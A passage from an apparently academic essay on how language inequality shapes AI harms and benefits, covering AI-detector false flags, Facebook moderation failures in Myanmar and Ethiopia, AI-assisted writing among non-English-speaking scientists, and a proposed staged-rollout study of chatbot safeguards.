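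Ta and Turner Lee (2023), in *How language gaps constrain generative AI development*, argue that such errors reinforce the dominance of standard American English and the idea that other ways of writing are inferior. Their argument is close to Bourdieu's view of how schools use the legitimate language. But it concerns attitudes, and the detector tests measured only false flags. How many flags lead to an accusation, and how many accusations lead to a lost degree, depends on what teachers do next.

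### Myanmar and northern Ethiopia

Case reports from social media describe harm that is beyond doubt, though the role of weak moderation is harder to establish. Reuters reported in *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* that Facebook had only one Burmese-speaking reviewer in 2014, a contractor in Dublin. A second started in early 2015. By mid-2018, Facebook had about 20 million users in Myanmar. At an outsourced site in Manila, the people who reviewed content from Myanmar spoke English, and one of them recalled telling the client that they didn't know the language.

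Facebook commissioned BSR, a corporate responsibility consultancy, to produce the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which draws on interviews with Facebook employees and about 60 other people. BSR found broad agreement that Facebook needed staff who knew Burmese and the local conflicts. Some interviewees doubted that software could handle Burmese, because so little translated Burmese was available to train it. Facebook had more than 60 staff working on Myanmar by then and planned to have 100 by the end of the year.

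BSR concluded that people had used Facebook to incite violence, but it called the relationship between posts and offline harm "not fully understood". It also blamed weak laws, long-standing prejudice and users' inexperience with online information. It found increased self-censorship, especially among activists, women and minorities. These people feared harassment or worse, which better Burmese would not have protected them from, whereas Bourdieu's villagers stayed silent because they expected others to look down on their speech.

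Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023) gives a more detailed account of one death in Ethiopia. In October 2021, during the war in the north, a Facebook page with over 50,000 followers posted the name and photograph of Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor. A second post named his neighbourhood. His son began reporting the posts on 14 October. On 3 November, a group of men followed the professor home and shot him dead. Facebook first responded to the son eight days later. Militants took over the family's house, and the professor's widow fled to Addis Ababa.

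A contractor employed about 25 people to moderate Facebook content from Ethiopia, a country of 117 million people. They covered three of its 85 languages. Meta told Amnesty International that it was later able to review content in four. It also said that it disagreed with Amnesty's findings but could not comment further because of a pending lawsuit.

The son says neighbours heard the killers refer to the Facebook post. His testimony is second-hand, but it links one post to one death far more closely than the evidence from Myanmar does. We can't know whether faster moderation would have saved the professor, since people had already seen the posts when his son first reported them.

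The case fits the theory of reproduction badly in one respect. The victim was a professor with plenty of cultural capital, and his attackers chose him because of his ethnicity. The gaps in moderation also extended beyond languages of low standing within the country. In internal documents from 2020, Meta acknowledged that it had too little capacity in Amharic, Ethiopia's federal working language. The relevant inequality was between Ethiopia's languages and those in which Meta had invested more.

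A company can gain millions of users in a country before it employs people who can read what those users write, and it may learn of a danger only after a crisis begins. Chatbot developers take a similar risk when they release a model in a language in which it has had no safety training. They may have better tools than Facebook had, because current models understand Burmese and Amharic better than the filters of 2018 did. However, native speakers judged many of the chatbots' Amharic answers in *TukaBench* off-target.

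Chatbots mostly don't spread harm in the same way. Amnesty International puts much of the blame on algorithms that promoted inflammatory posts to hold people's attention, and argues that better moderation alone would not have been enough. A chatbot normally answers one person in private. It could help someone write a hateful post, but another system has to deliver that post to thousands of readers. Privacy also makes dangerous answers harder to detect. The professor's son could see the posts and report them, but only the user sees a dangerous answer about medicine, and the user may not recognise it as dangerous.

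### AI as a substitute for English

AI may also reduce what people lose by not knowing English well. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) tracks an outcome that matters in a scientist's career, the number of papers posted on three preprint sites, where scientists share work before a journal publishes it. It compares scientists before and after they began writing with AI, using similar scientists who had not done so as a control.

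Researchers who adopted AI substantially increased their output. According to the study, the gains were more modest for those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries than for other groups. Their gains ranged from 23.7% on one site to 46.2% on another. The researchers behind the study infer that science is likely to shift towards countries where English is not the native language. That would be the reverse of reproduction, because people who started with less linguistic capital would be catching up.

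The comparison has weaknesses. Scientists may turn to AI when they have several papers to write up, in which case their output would have risen anyway. As in the work of Dalaman and colleagues, names are a poor guide to who speaks English natively. Papers, like degrees, may also count for less once everyone has more of them, though those who gained the most would still have improved their relative position.

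The scientists who need help with English also seem to be the ones using AI to write. According to *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025), AI-assisted writing increased most in countries where adults' English is weakest. The correlation between a country's English score and the increase was −0.65, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

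This finding is compatible with the Microsoft study, in which people used AI less where their languages had little text, because the two studies cover very different people. A Korean or Brazilian chemist already has a doctorate, results to report and enough English to check a draft, and AI supplies the missing polish. A farmer who speaks only Fon lacks most of what the chemist has, and a chatbot that writes elegant English gives him little he can convert into other advantages.

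AI could therefore narrow the gap between second-language scientists and native speakers while widening the gap between those scientists and their less educated neighbours. A national average could show AI reducing linguistic disadvantage even if the country's poorest speakers were falling further behind.

### A study that could decide the matter

Daepp and Slaughter suggest using the release of improved models as a natural experiment, to see whether people use AI more once it works better in their language. A similar experiment could test for lasting harm, but it would have to isolate the effect of safety. A new model usually brings better language ability, better safety and new features at once, as happened in South Korea. A company would instead have to leave the model's general abilities alone and change only its safeguards in one language, for example by adding a guard model or a few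 thousand training examples like those in RefusEU.

The company could introduce the change region by region, in random order, within a country where some people know English well and others don't. Companies often release updates in stages, so the study wouldn't have to delay a finished fix for longer than usual. Before the release, researchers would record participants' schooling, income and command of English. Afterwards, if the participants consented, the researchers would check their clinic records, fraud losses, benefit decisions and exam results. The study would need to include people who don't use chatbots, because a better product attracts new users and could increase the total number of bad answers even as the rate falls.

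The comparison should test whether the fix changes the gap in serious losses between people with little English and people with good English. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after two years in the regions still waiting for the fix, 3.0% of people with little English and 1.5% of those with good English have had serious losses. In the regions that got the fix first, the figures are 2.4% and 1.4%, so the gap is 1.0 percentage point instead of 1.5.

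| Regions | Little English | Good English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still waiting for the fix | 3.0% | 1.5% | 1.5 points |
| Fixed first | 2.4% | 1.4% | 1.0 point |

The fix would have removed a third of the gap, which would be strong evidence that weak safeguards had been adding to disadvantage. If harmful answers fell sharply but the gap stayed at 1.5 points, the fifth claim would be wrong for these people, at least over two years.

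Such a study would have to be large because lasting losses are rare. At the rates in the earlier calculation (9 losses per 10,000 risky questions before the fix and 1 afterwards), researchers would need roughly 12,000 risky questions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If each user asked one such question a month, that would take about 1,000 users per group for a year, and many more people once non-users were included. Failed exams and unpaid debts could show up within a few years, but reproduction in Bourdieu's full sense, from parents to children, would take a generation to observe.

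Universities could run a cheaper test of the detectors much sooner. They already know who was accused of cheating, what the panel decided and who graduated. Where some departments stopped using a detector before others, researchers could compare how accusations against second-language writers and those students' graduation rates changed in each department.
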